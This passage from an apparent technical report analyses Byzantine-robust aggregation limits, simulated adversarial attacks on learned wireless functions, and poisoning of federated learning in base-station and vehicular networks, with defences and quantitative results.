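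### One participant can set a plain average to any value

Poisoning a plain average is simpler still. Suppose ten domains each send one number, and the nine honest numbers add up to $S$. An attacker who wants the average to be $T$ sends

$$v = 10T - S$$

The average is then $(S + 10T - S)/10 = T$. If the honest numbers add up to 2.0 and the attacker wants an average of 0.8, it sends 6.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same trick works for any weighted sum that gives the attacker a nonzero weight. It also works on every parameter of a model at once.

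The attacker needs only an estimate of $S$. If the estimate is off by 0.1, the average misses its target by only 0.01. A participant can base the estimate on the shared model from earlier rounds.

A value of 6.0 is easy to spot among numbers near 0.2. An operator could limit how far any value may lie from the rest, which would cap the attacker's influence at a tenth of that limit. But the limit has to be wide enough for honest sites that really are different, and all the more sophisticated rules have the same problem.

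### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call a participant that may send anything at all *Byzantine*, after an old puzzle about generals who cannot trust each other's messages. If $f$ of $n$ participants are Byzantine, the robust aggregation rules have these limits:

| Rule | How it combines the updates | Dishonest participants it tolerates | Out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages everything | None | 0 |
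| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end, then averages the rest | A share of up to $\beta$, which must be below half | At most 4 |
| Krum | Selects the one update that is closest to its neighbours | $2f + 2 < n$ | 3 |

The median works because a minority of dishonest values, however extreme, cannot move it outside the range of the honest ones.

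Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates rather than individual parameters. For each update, the operator adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the smallest total. If the operator measured distances to all the updates instead, one attacker could send an enormous update to shift the mean, and a second could send an update at the new mean and have it selected.

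In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out a mistake in the original analysis of Krum, which treated the winning update as if it were chosen in advance, although the choice depends on the data. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) later prove an error bound for Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that holds whenever the dishonest participants are a minority. They also give the first such proof for MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates and which engineers already preferred in practice.

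When all the honest participants draw their data from the same source, these rules work very well. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied $n$ participants with $s$ examples each, a share $\alpha$ of whom are dishonest. For well-behaved problems with a single best answer, no method can get the error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

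and the trimmed mean achieves this. With 100 participants, ten of them dishonest, the two terms in the brackets are equal, so the attackers roughly double the error. Four times as much data per participant halves it again. An operator could in principle buy its way out of the problem by collecting more data.

That result applies to a fairly small number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 in the worst case.

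### What happens when honest domains differ

Real domains draw their data from different sources, so their correct reports can differ. Suppose nine honest domains report on a parameter, and five correctly send 0 while four correctly send 1. The median is 0. If two attackers join and send 1, a value that some honest domains report, there are six 1s and five 0s, and the median becomes 1.

The other rules give the following results on the same numbers, if the operator sets the trimmed mean and Krum to tolerate two attackers:

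| Rule | Nine honest domains | With two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Krum | 0 | 1 |

The attackers make up only 18% of the participants, well within the limit of every robust rule. The median's guarantee still holds, because 1 is within the range of honest values, but it gives little protection when those values cover the whole range that matters. Even without the attackers, the median was a poor summary because it did not reflect four of the nine honest domains.

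Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this weakness with what they call a *mimic attack*, in which every attacker copies the same honest participant. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. They tested it on digit recognition with five attackers among 25 participants, where each honest participant held only some of the digits. The model's accuracy was 93% with the plain average, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum.

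So the plain average can be the safest choice, as long as something stops the attackers from sending extreme values. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves a version of this for attackers who can only falsify the labels in their training data (the answers the model is supposed to learn). If the participants' data differ enough, the average's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. An operator who could force each site to run the genuine training software, perhaps with the confidential computing that the Hexa-X-II project proposes, would come closer to limiting the factory to false labels. Without that control, the operator has to assume that the factory can send any update.

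Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing* as a remedy. The operator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates do. In the mimic test, groups of two raised the median's accuracy to 79% and Krum's to 53%. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that with groups of two, a rule that tolerated just under half of the participants being malicious may tolerate only a quarter.

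### The error that no rule can remove

Suppose that nine of ten domains send 0 and the tenth sends 1. The right average is 0.1 if the tenth is an honest factory with unusual radio conditions, and 0 if it is sending a false value. The operator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must treat them the same way, and its answer will be off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

The general version is hardly more complicated. Let a share $\delta$ of the participants send $D$ while the rest send 0. The two possible right answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the error is at least $\delta D / 2$ in one case. If everyone is honest, the variance of the updates is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. It follows that

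$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 D^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

Karimireddy and colleagues use the same two-case argument to prove a lower bound of order $\delta\zeta^2$ on the error in training a whole model. Longer training does not help, because it does not reveal who is honest. They also prove that a robust rule with bucketing matches this bound up to a constant factor. Every rule that uses only the updates therefore faces the problem of the honest but unusual factory, which an automatic exclusion rule might shut out.

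The error disappears, though, if there are no attackers or if the honest domains agree. For ten participants, Bareilles and colleagues' universal lower bound, $f/(n-2f)$, means the worst-case squared error is at least 0.125 times the honest variance with one attacker, 0.33 times with two, 0.75 times with three and 2 times with four. One dishonest factory among ten similar ones is a minor problem, but four among ten very different ones could make the shared model useless.

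Differences between domains can also lower the number of attackers that training can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences with two quantities. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and $B$ measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. They prove that the dishonest share has to stay below

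$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is one half if $B = 0$, a third if $B^2 = 1$ and a tenth if $B^2 = 8$. Above the limit, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (September 2026). They calculated these quantities for regression, where a model learns to predict a number, instead of assuming values for them. In linear regression, $B^2$ falls in proportion to the number of fresh examples that each participant uses per round, so training can tolerate any minority of attackers if there is enough fresh data. Collecting more data does not remove the error that comes from real differences between honest participants.

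This would suit radio measurements, which are plentiful, but the proof assumes that each batch is new and independent. A robot that stands still all night mostly repeats the same measurement. The proof also assumes that the inputs have the same statistical spread at every honest site, which would not hold across a metal-filled factory and an open car park without some correction.

The one real exception to the lower bound is when a single model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly. Honest updates then become more alike during training, and false ones begin to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case despite a small share of attackers, and they argue that large neural networks can usually fit all the honest data. Whether the shared demand model could do so would depend on its inputs. If two factories have identical inputs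 but different demand, no single model can fit both, however large it is. Adding a description of each site to the inputs might fix that.

### One owner with many identities

Every limit so far is a share of participants, regardless of who owns them. If nine companies each connect one gateway to the operator's training scheme and a tenth company connects ten, the tenth company controls ten of the 19 participants and can set the median to any value it likes. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. Authentication does not prevent it if all ten gateways are genuine.

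An operator could allow one vote per owner. That would stop the simplest version of the attack, but a company with 40 real factories would then have no more influence than a company with one, and an attacker could still set up shell companies. A supplier whose software runs in many factories might also corrupt all of them at once without owning any. Those factories would look to the operator like independent participants that happen to agree.

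The operator also has to tell most of the rules how many attackers to expect. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that too low a guess can make the error arbitrarily large. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, for example, has no defence against a second attacker who sends an enormous number. Guessing too high has a cost as well. If the operator prepares for $\hat f$ attackers and there are really $f$, the worst-case squared error is proportional to

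$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With 100 participants who are all honest, this factor is 0.11 if the operator prepares for ten attackers and 0.67 if it prepares for 40. An operator that is unsure how many identities one owner controls has to prepare for the larger number and accept a worse model even when nobody attacks.

Random selection makes it harder still. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) model a wireless system in which a server at the base station picks some of the participants at random each round, and an attacker can control or impersonate several of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants are dishonest and the server picks ten per round. At least half of the ten will be dishonest in about 2.5% of rounds, and in those rounds no robust rule offers any guarantee. The chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 92%.

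### Other assumptions that a real network breaks

The basic proofs assume that every participant answers in every round, but vehicles lose coverage and factories shut down for maintenance. If three of eleven participants are dishonest and five honest ones drop out, the attackers make up three of the remaining six, or half.

Most of the rules also give every participant equal weight. A participant therefore gains nothing by misreporting how many examples it has, but a site with 100 examples has as much influence as one with 100,000.

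The guarantees cover only overall accuracy. Neither Karimireddy and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues analyze backdoors. A rule that keeps the combined update close to the average of the honest updates limits general damage, but a small change to the parameters might be enough to plant a backdoor.

However, these proofs assume that the attackers know every honest update before choosing their own and that they coordinate perfectly. The factory sees only its own data and the shared model it receives each round, so it would probably do less damage than the worst case allows. Simulations can measure how much less by giving the attacker more realistic knowledge.

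## Simulated attacks on learned radio functions

Researchers usually test attacks on radio models entirely in software. They simulate thousands of radio channels, train a model on most of them and keep the rest for testing. Then they change the model's inputs within a fixed limit and measure how far its accuracy, or the users' data rate, falls. A good test also includes random changes of the same size, because a model that fails under ordinary errors is unreliable even without an attacker.

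Radio engineers often state the limit in decibels (dB), which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A disturbance at 0 dB has as much power as the legitimate signal, one at −4 dB has about 40% as much, and one at −10 dB has a tenth.

In some simulations, the attacker edits the model's input directly. If the true input is $x$, the model receives $x + \delta$, and the attacker chooses every number in $\delta$. In others, the attacker has to transmit a radio signal $z$, and the victim's antenna receives

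$$y = Hs + Gz + n$$

Here $s$ is the legitimate signal, $H$ is the channel it travels through, $G$ is the channel from the attacker to the victim and $n$ is noise. Walls, distance and movement affect $G$, so the attacker may not know what its signal will look like when it arrives.

The assumption that an attacker can edit a model's inputs directly makes sense for a dishonest subnetwork but is odd for an outsider with a transmitter. The car-parts factory's robots write their own reports, so the factory can put any number in them. However, many of the simulations let the attacker change every input to the model, and the factory can't edit reports from other sites.

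### False positions and power allocation

A *massive MIMO* base station has many antennas and serves several users at once, so it must divide its transmit power among them. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) describes attacks on models that do this using only the users' positions. The simulation had four cells, each with five users and a 100-antenna base station that could transmit at most 500 milliwatts. Each model took the coordinates of all 20 users and set the power for the five in one cell.

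The attacker had white-box access and shifted the users' positions to make the model allocate more than 500 milliwatts in total. Shifting each position by 28 cm with PGD, the repeated gradient method, succeeded in 85% or 90% of the 500 test cases, depending on how the base station formed its beams. Random shifts of the same size succeeded in only 8–9%. The larger of the two models tested was more accurate in normal use but easier to attack.

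An impossible allocation doesn't necessarily harm anyone, because a fixed rule could scale the powers down to the limit or the base station could fall back to a conventional method. Manoj and colleagues did not measure the data rates users would get after such a correction. An operator would need the rule anyway, since satellite positioning is often wrong by more than 28 cm and even random errors of that size sometimes made the model fail. The attack also altered the position data of all 20 users, while the factory could falsify only its own robots' positions.

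An attacker can use a single disturbance against many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) presents such universal disturbances for the same task. They succeeded in up to 60% of cases with white-box access and up to 40% without it. Training on attacked inputs made the models significantly more robust, according to *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022). *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) describes another defence, a filter that cleans the inputs without retraining the model.

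### False interference reports

In a shared system, a false report can also affect other users. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (Ghasemi, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2023) simulated 20 to 50 pairs of nearby devices, each with one transmitter and one receiver. The pairs sent a central computer measurements of their own signals and of the interference between pairs. A *graph neural network*, which treats the pairs as points and the interference as lines between them, then set how each transmitter aimed its signal. The attacker could read and alter the measurements but did not know the model.

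The most damaging attack exaggerated the interference. With 30 pairs, altering about 27 of the 870 interference measurements reduced the total quality of communication, a weighted sum of data rates, by about 94%. This attack was limited in the number of changes but not in their total size. When the total size was also limited, exaggerating interference reduced the weighted sum by only about 6%, while understating the pairs' own signals reduced it by up to 35%.

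In a simpler test, the attacker erased one randomly chosen pair's measurement of its own signal, and the network lost at most 2.6% of its quality. One dishonest receiver could probably do more damage, because in a network of 30 pairs it would report 29 interference measurements. But those would all describe interference at one place, whereas the 27 changes in the most damaging attack were spread randomly across the network.

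The 94% figure may also overstate the harm. Ghasemi and colleagues define the attacker's goal as reducing the quality calculated from the *falsified* measurements, but real signals would still travel through the true channels. If the reported losses use the same calculation, they partly measure errors in the central computer's estimate of quality, and users might lose much less.

### Beam prediction

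*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulated beam prediction for a base station in downtown Boston. Each device reported the signal strength of 13 test beams, and the model chose one of 128 narrow beams. The attacker changed the reported strengths directly.

| Size of the change | Best beam chosen, white-box attack | Best beam chosen, black-box attack |
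|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| −20 dB | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| −10 dB | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| 0 dB | 4.7% | 7.2% |

A change of −10 dB is about 32% as large as the list of measurements itself, because decibels compare squared sizes here. Khan and colleagues did not compare the attack with random errors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the attacker's careful design rather than from the size of the change.

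Under the white-box attack at −10 dB, the best beam was not among the model's top three choices in 46% of cases, compared with about 2% normally. Missing the best beam is sometimes harmless because neighbouring beams overlap, but many of the errors were probably more serious than choosing a neighbouring beam. The study gives no data rates under attack to confirm this.

A dishonest robot could make these changes, but it would mainly ruin its own connection. To misdirect another company's beam, it would have to alter that company's reports or disturb its measurements by radio, which is much harder than adding a number to a list.

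Khan and colleagues also trained a network to filter out the disturbances before they reach the model. This filter raised accuracy under the white-box attack at −10 dB from 45.5% to 83.2%, and training the filter and model further together raised it to 87.4%. The attacker in this test knew the beam model but not the filter, so an attacker who knew both might do more damage.

### A radio attack on channel feedback

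In networks that use different frequencies for transmissions to and from devices, a base station cannot directly measure the channel to a device. Instead, it transmits known signals called *pilots*, and the device estimates the channel from what it receives. In the two-sided learned design, the device's model compresses this estimate and the base station's model reconstructs it. The base station then uses the reconstructed estimate to aim its beams.

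Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated an attacker who transmits during the pilots, corrupting the device's channel estimate before compression. The device's 208-bit report then reaches the base station without bit errors, so the usual checks for transmission errors don't detect the attack.

The simulated base station and attacker each had 32 antennas, and the device had one. The attacker's signal could have at most 40% of the pilots' energy. The attacker knew the models, the pilots, and the statistics of its own channel to the device, including the direction of the direct path. It did not know the exact state of that channel, or anything about the current channel between the base station and the device. Beforehand, it trained a neural network to generate signals that maximized the final error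 across many simulated channels.

In these results, the direct path from the attacker carried ten times the power of the reflections. The error is a share of the true channel's energy.

| What the attacker transmits | Error in the reconstructed channel | Data rate, bits per second per hertz |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 3.290 |
| Random noise in all directions | 9% | 3.277 |
| Random noise aimed at the device | 36% | 2.988 |
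| A signal designed to spoil the device's estimate | 66% | 2.662 |
| The learned attack signal | 121% | 2.429 |

The learned attack reduced the data rate by 26%, while untargeted noise of the same energy reduced it by less than half a percent. Under the learned attack, the reconstructed channel had an error above 100%, which is worse than assuming a channel of zero. When Zhai and colleagues allowed the attacker as much energy as the pilots, the data rate fell to 1.684, about half its normal value.

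Noise aimed at the device is a fairer comparison than untargeted noise, because it needs no knowledge of the models. It reduced the data rate by 9%. It delivered almost the same amount of energy to the device as the learned attack, so most of the remaining difference came from the shape of the signal. The learned compression also mattered. The signal designed to spoil the device's estimate caused a larger error in the device than the learned attack did, but a smaller one after reconstruction.

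The attack was much weaker without a direct path, reducing the data rate by only about 2%. The loss rose to 29% if the attacker knew the exact state of its channel to the device. A factory full of metal machinery may block many direct paths, and an attacker would find it hard to track the reflections because they change whenever something moves.

As a defence, Zhai and colleagues retrained the compression and reconstruction networks on corrupted pilots, then let the attacker design a new signal against the retrained system. Retraining raised the data rate from 2.429 to 2.586, recovering only about 18% of the loss. Under the stronger attack, it raised the rate from 1.684 to 2.251, recovering about 35%. They trained a separate defence for each channel type and attack strength, but a real operator would not know in advance which one to use.

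### Neural receivers and attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A *neural receiver* replaces several of the steps that turn a radio signal into bits. It estimates how likely each bit is to be 0 or 1, and a conventional decoder uses these estimates to correct errors. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) ran standard gradient attacks through both the receiver and the decoder. The attacks did little more damage than random noise of the same power.

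Saini and colleagues traced the attacks' failure to the decoder, which repeatedly applies the function tanh. This function is almost flat for large inputs, so tanh(5) and tanh(6) differ by less than 0.0001. When the receiver assigns high confidence to its bits, a small change in the signal therefore barely changes the decoder's output, and the gradient nearly vanishes. It shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 over ten rounds of decoding. The attacks' failure does not show that the receiver was robust, because the attack programs had almost no gradient to guide them.

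Saini and colleagues then tried two other ways to guide the attack. One used the bit estimates before they entered the decoder, and the other used the results of every decoding round, including the early ones where the gradient was still large. On two receivers with different designs, both methods caused 10 to 10,000 times as many unrecoverable blocks of data as the standard attacks did.

The practical effect depends on how rare such blocks were before the attack. If their share rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, few users would notice, because mobile networks routinely resend lost blocks. A rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten would be more serious, particularly for a machine that cannot wait for a block to be resent.

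The attacker also knew the receiver and the exact channel, and placed the disturbance directly at the receiving antennas. Saini and colleagues describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not an attack that somebody could carry out over the air. They did test disturbances on channels other than those they were designed for. In these tests, at low power, disturbances designed from the estimates before the decoder caused up to 1,000 times as many lost blocks as those designed from the decoding rounds.

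### Semantic communication

*Semantic communication* sends the information that a receiver needs for a task instead of reproducing every bit. For example, a factory camera might send the positions of people near a robot rather than the full picture. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, explain that ordinary authentication and encryption still work if this compression stays separate from transmission. Some designs merge the two, using a neural network to turn the important features of the input directly into a radio signal. This works well over poor channels, but it makes conventional digital encryption difficult.

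Merging them could also make attacks harder to detect. A conventional receiver can check whether it has exactly the bits that the sender transmitted. A receiver that only reconstructs an approximate signal has to accept small differences, and an attacker could try to keep its changes small enough to be accepted.

Semantic systems are not necessarily easier to attack than conventional ones. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) compares the minimum power an attacker needs against each, including for the transmission of channel measurements, and argues that semantic systems are more robust than expected. But such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of attack. Against the conventional system, one attack needed as little as half the power of another to cause the same error.

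Those power figures apply to disturbances of the radio signal. An attacker could instead interfere with the knowledge that gives a message its meaning:

- In *context injection*, the attacker supplies false background information, so that the receiver misinterprets a message that arrived correctly.
- In *ontology poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the shared description of concepts and how they are related. A receiver might then treat "person" and "obstacle" as the same thing.
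- In *reward manipulation*, the attacker falsifies the feedback from which the system learns what is worth sending.

These attacks require permission to contribute information or feedback, not a transmitter, and a partly untrusted domain may well have that permission. A simulation would have to measure what the receiver does, such as whether a robot stops for a person, because the radio signal could be perfect.

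### Sharing spectrum and power among in-X subnetworks

In-X subnetworks, the tiny radio cells inside robots and vehicles, interfere with each other when they are close together. Researchers have proposed learned methods to divide the spectrum between them and set their transmit powers. *Learning to Maximize Energy Efficiency in 6G in-X Subnetworks* (Adeogun, 2026) simulated ten subnetworks in a factory area of 10 by 10 metres. A graph neural network set the transmit powers using each device's position, the strength of its own link and the interference between subnetworks. Compared with constant full power, it increased energy efficiency by up to 1,341% or the total data rate by up to 24.7%, depending on which goal it was trained for.

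Adeogun's study did not include an attacker. The simulation by Ghasemi and colleagues is a close parallel because it also used a graph neural network to manage interference between nearby devices. However, its attacker was an outsider who altered many device pairs' measurements, whereas a dishonest subnetwork would more likely falsify its own.

A small example shows how that could work. Suppose subnetworks A and B each have a link of strength 1 and a maximum power of 1. The interference between them has a strength of 0.05 and the noise is 0.01. With both at full power, each gets a data rate of

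$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{0.05 + 0.01}\right) \approx 4.14$$

Now B falsely reports that the interference it receives from A is 1 instead of 0.05, and that its own link has a strength of 1.1. A controller that wants the highest total data rate would calculate the following totals:

| Who transmits | Total from honest reports | Total after B's false report |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.29 | 5.21 |
| Only A | 6.66 | 6.66 |
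| Only B | 6.66 | 6.79 |

The controller switches A off, so B's actual data rate rises from 4.14 to 6.66, A's falls to zero, and the actual total falls by about 20%. B also has an obvious motive, which many of the simulated attackers lack.

A conventional program that finds the best powers would make the same mistake, because the error is in the report. A neural network that accurately imitates such a program would have the same weakness, even if it resisted small gradient-based disturbances well. The operator's best protection would be to compare reports. B claims to receive a very strong signal from A, while A reports only weak interference from B. Obstacles or uneven spacing between the devices could explain the difference, but it is odd enough to check against their positions.

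### How much the attacker has to know

Some studies also test attacks designed on an imitation of the target model, because the usual objection to these simulations is that no real attacker would know the model's parameters.

| Attack | White-box result | Result using an imitation | Result of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power allocation with simple beams, 28 cm | 85% succeed | 25% succeed | 9% succeed |
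| Power allocation with interference-suppressing beams, 28 cm | 90% succeed | 9% succeed | 8–9% succeed |
| Beam prediction, −10 dB | Accuracy falls to 45.5% | Accuracy falls to 47.8% | Not compared |

The power-allocation results come from Manoj and colleagues and the beam results from Khan and colleagues. The objection is largely right for power allocation, where losing access to the model removed most of the attack's advantage with one method of forming beams and all of it with the other. White-box success was higher with the second method, where the attack did not transfer at all, so it is a poor guide to what a black-box attacker could do.

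In beam prediction, the imitation worked almost as well as the original. Khan and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but they trained the imitation on the same samples as the target, which an outsider would not normally have. The factory would have only the data its own robots had contributed, so its imitation might be accurate on its own site and poor elsewhere. Bui and colleagues also describe black-box attacks that work from a model's outputs, in some cases only its final decisions. A device can often observe these decisions because it can tell which beam or how much capacity it received.

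White-box access is sometimes realistic too. Khan and colleagues point out that a base station might use a public or standardised model. With learned channel feedback, half of the system runs inside the device, and the device's owner may be able to extract that half.

Zhai and colleagues assumed perfect timing in their simulation, which is a smaller obstacle to a real attack than it may seem. Every connected device already has to follow the base station's timing to communicate. Each simulated pilot signal also had a guard interval of about two microseconds, in which radio waves travel some 600 metres, so an attacker on the same site could probably stay within it. However, even a timing error smaller than this interval would change the attack signal across the different frequencies.

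The assumption about equipment is more demanding. The simulated attacker had as many antennas as the base station and, on average, an equally strong channel to the device for each antenna. Being close to the victim would help with channel strength. In free space, a transmitter ten times closer needs a hundredth of the power, so a machine on the factory floor could compete with a distant base station. It would still need a large antenna array and a clear view of the target.

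An attack can still work when the attacker's knowledge of its channel is somewhat wrong. Zhai and colleagues trained one attack for a weaker direct path than the attacker really had, and it still reduced the data rate to 2.078, compared with 2.006 for an attack trained on the right conditions. They varied only the strength of the direct path, not its direction. Against a moving robot, the attacker would have to track the direction as well.

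## Simulated poisoning of models trained by several domains

When several domains train a model together, one domain's false update can worsen decisions in all of them. To measure the damage, researchers simulate a group of participants, make some of them dishonest, run many rounds of federated learning and compare the result with an honestly trained model. Most of these studies measure only the model's accuracy. A 2025 simulation of energy saving is more informative because it also measures users' data rates.

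### A model that puts base stations to sleep

*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates one large base station and 20 small ones. The large station is always on to maintain coverage. The small stations add capacity but waste energy at quiet times, so a model at each one chooses between staying active, sleeping, which uses half as much energy, and deep sleep, which uses 15% as much but takes longer to wake from.

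The model's inputs are the recent traffic at its own station and at the large one, the station's current throughput, and whether the station is asleep. It learns by trial and error. After each choice it receives a reward

$$r = 0.25\,b - \epsilon - 0.05\,P$$

where $b$ is throughput, $\epsilon$ is the rate of packet loss and $P$ is the energy used. For each mode $a$ in a situation $s$, the model estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that will follow, and the station takes the mode with the highest estimate. Honest training reduces the squared error

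$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma = 0.8$ makes later rewards count for less.

All 20 stations train copies of the same small neural network of about 3,300 parameters. The large station takes a plain average of the copies and sends it back, and the small stations use the new model immediately. The small stations have between 3 and 11 users each and different amounts of traffic, so their updates differ even without an attack.

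### Three attacks by three stations

In the data poisoning attack, three dishonest stations changed the high rewards in their own memory to negative ones. This affected about 5% of their records. They then trained normally.

The other two attacks are model poisoning. In one, which can be called the *reversed-goal attack*, the dishonest stations minimise a different error:

$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + Q(s,a)\big)^2 + \omega\,\lVert\theta_{\text{local}} - \theta_{\text{shared}}\rVert^2$$

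The plus sign before $Q(s,a)$ makes the model learn the negative of the true reward, so the mode with the highest estimate is the worst one. The last term penalises parameters far from the shared model, which makes the update look less suspicious. This distance is measured from the current shared model, so small harmful steps can add up over many rounds.

The third attack needs no training data. The dishonest stations behave normally at first and collect the shared model they receive each round. They use the collected models to train a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other tries to tell them from real examples. The GAN produces only the output layer, roughly 100 of the model's 3,300 parameters, because one example per round is not enough to learn the rest. To attack, the stations feed the GAN a different kind of random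 noise than they used in training, and it produces an output layer that resembles a genuine one but contains the wrong information.

| Attack by three of the 20 stations | Change in throughput | Change in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | −10.2% | −3.9% |
| Generated output layer | −36.5% | −28.7% |
| Reversed goal | −69.3% | −79.5% |

If traffic were spread evenly, three stations that switched themselves off would reduce it by at most about 15%. Both model poisoning attacks reduced it by far more, so much of the loss must have come from honest stations that followed the poisoned model. The data poisoning attack did less harm than switching off would have done.

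Energy efficiency here means data delivered per unit of energy, so the table also allows a rough estimate of energy use. If both columns describe the same runs, the generated layer reduced energy use by about 11%, probably by putting stations to sleep too often. The reversed goal raised energy use by about 50% while cutting throughput by more than two thirds, which fits a model that keeps stations awake when they have little to send and puts them to sleep when they are busy.

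### Why data poisoning did less

A false record has an effect only when the station uses it in training. Each training step used 256 records, so on average about 13 of them would be false and the other 243 would move the model back towards the right answer. When an attacker writes the update directly, no correct records inside its own station counteract the attack.

Although only about 0.75% of the records in the whole scheme were false, they reduced throughput by a tenth. An attacker could falsify more records, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this would make its updates easier to recognise.

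*Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2024) also finds that model poisoning typically reduces accuracy more than data poisoning does. However, more people can carry out data poisoning. In spectrum sharing, devices train a model on the radio signals they detect, so a jammer can corrupt the training data without breaking into any device.

Forcing every site to run the genuine training software would limit dishonest stations to attacking with false data. In this simulation, that would have reduced the worst loss of throughput from 69% to about 10%, which is a rough estimate of the measure's benefit.

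### Three defences for the sleeping stations

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences. The table shows how much throughput and energy efficiency each one preserved, as a percentage of the level in a network without attackers. They made the data poisoning test harder by using five dishonest stations.

| Defence | Data poisoning | Generated output layer | Reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, as tested | At least 95% for both | Little better than no defence | At best 75% and 72% |
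| Autoencoder | Almost 100% for both | About 82% and 78% | 81% and 82% |
| Knowledge distillation | At least 95% for both | 95% and 96% | Almost 100% and at least 94% |

The poor results for Krum are weak evidence about the real rule, which keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours. According to the paper's formulas, the server instead reduced each update to one number, its distance from the previous shared model, and chose the station with the most typical number. An update of ordinary size in a harmful direction would easily pass this test.

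An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The server trained one on the few most typical updates and excluded every station whose update the autoencoder reconstructed with above-average error. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is always above average, so this rule would exclude honest stations even when nobody was attacking. Those with unusual updates would probably be excluded most often.

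*Knowledge distillation* trains one model to imitate another's outputs, without copying its parameters. Each station keeps its own model, which makes the decisions, and a copy of the shared model. It runs both on its local data. The station's own model learns from the copy unless their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. In that case, it only teaches the copy, which the station then sends back to the server. This defence works without identifying the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on partway through a reversed-goal attack, energy efficiency and throughput recovered.

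They also derive an upper limit on how often any poisoning attack could make an honest station choose the wrong mode. The proof assumes that a station can learn the best choice from its own data alone, in which case it has little need for a shared model. The proof does not cover new sites with few records, which have the most to gain from joint training.

### False labels passed from vehicle to vehicle

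*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) describes federated learning without a central server. Simulated vehicles trained models to detect attackers who flood the vehicular network with messages. Each vehicle averaged its model with those of the vehicles in radio range, trained it further and passed it on. A vehicle could therefore influence the models of vehicles that were never within its range.

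The simulation used a public data set of road safety messages from 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data to train on. Their training sets ranged from 86 to 2,514 messages. Vehicles that trained alone were right 68.1% of the time on average, and cooperation raised this to 80.0%. The least accurate vehicle improved from 47% to 70%.

Demir and colleagues then flipped labels in some vehicles, so that harmless messages counted as malicious and malicious ones as harmless. The table gives the average accuracy afterwards.

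| Poisoned vehicles | A quarter of labels flipped | Half flipped | Three quarters flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

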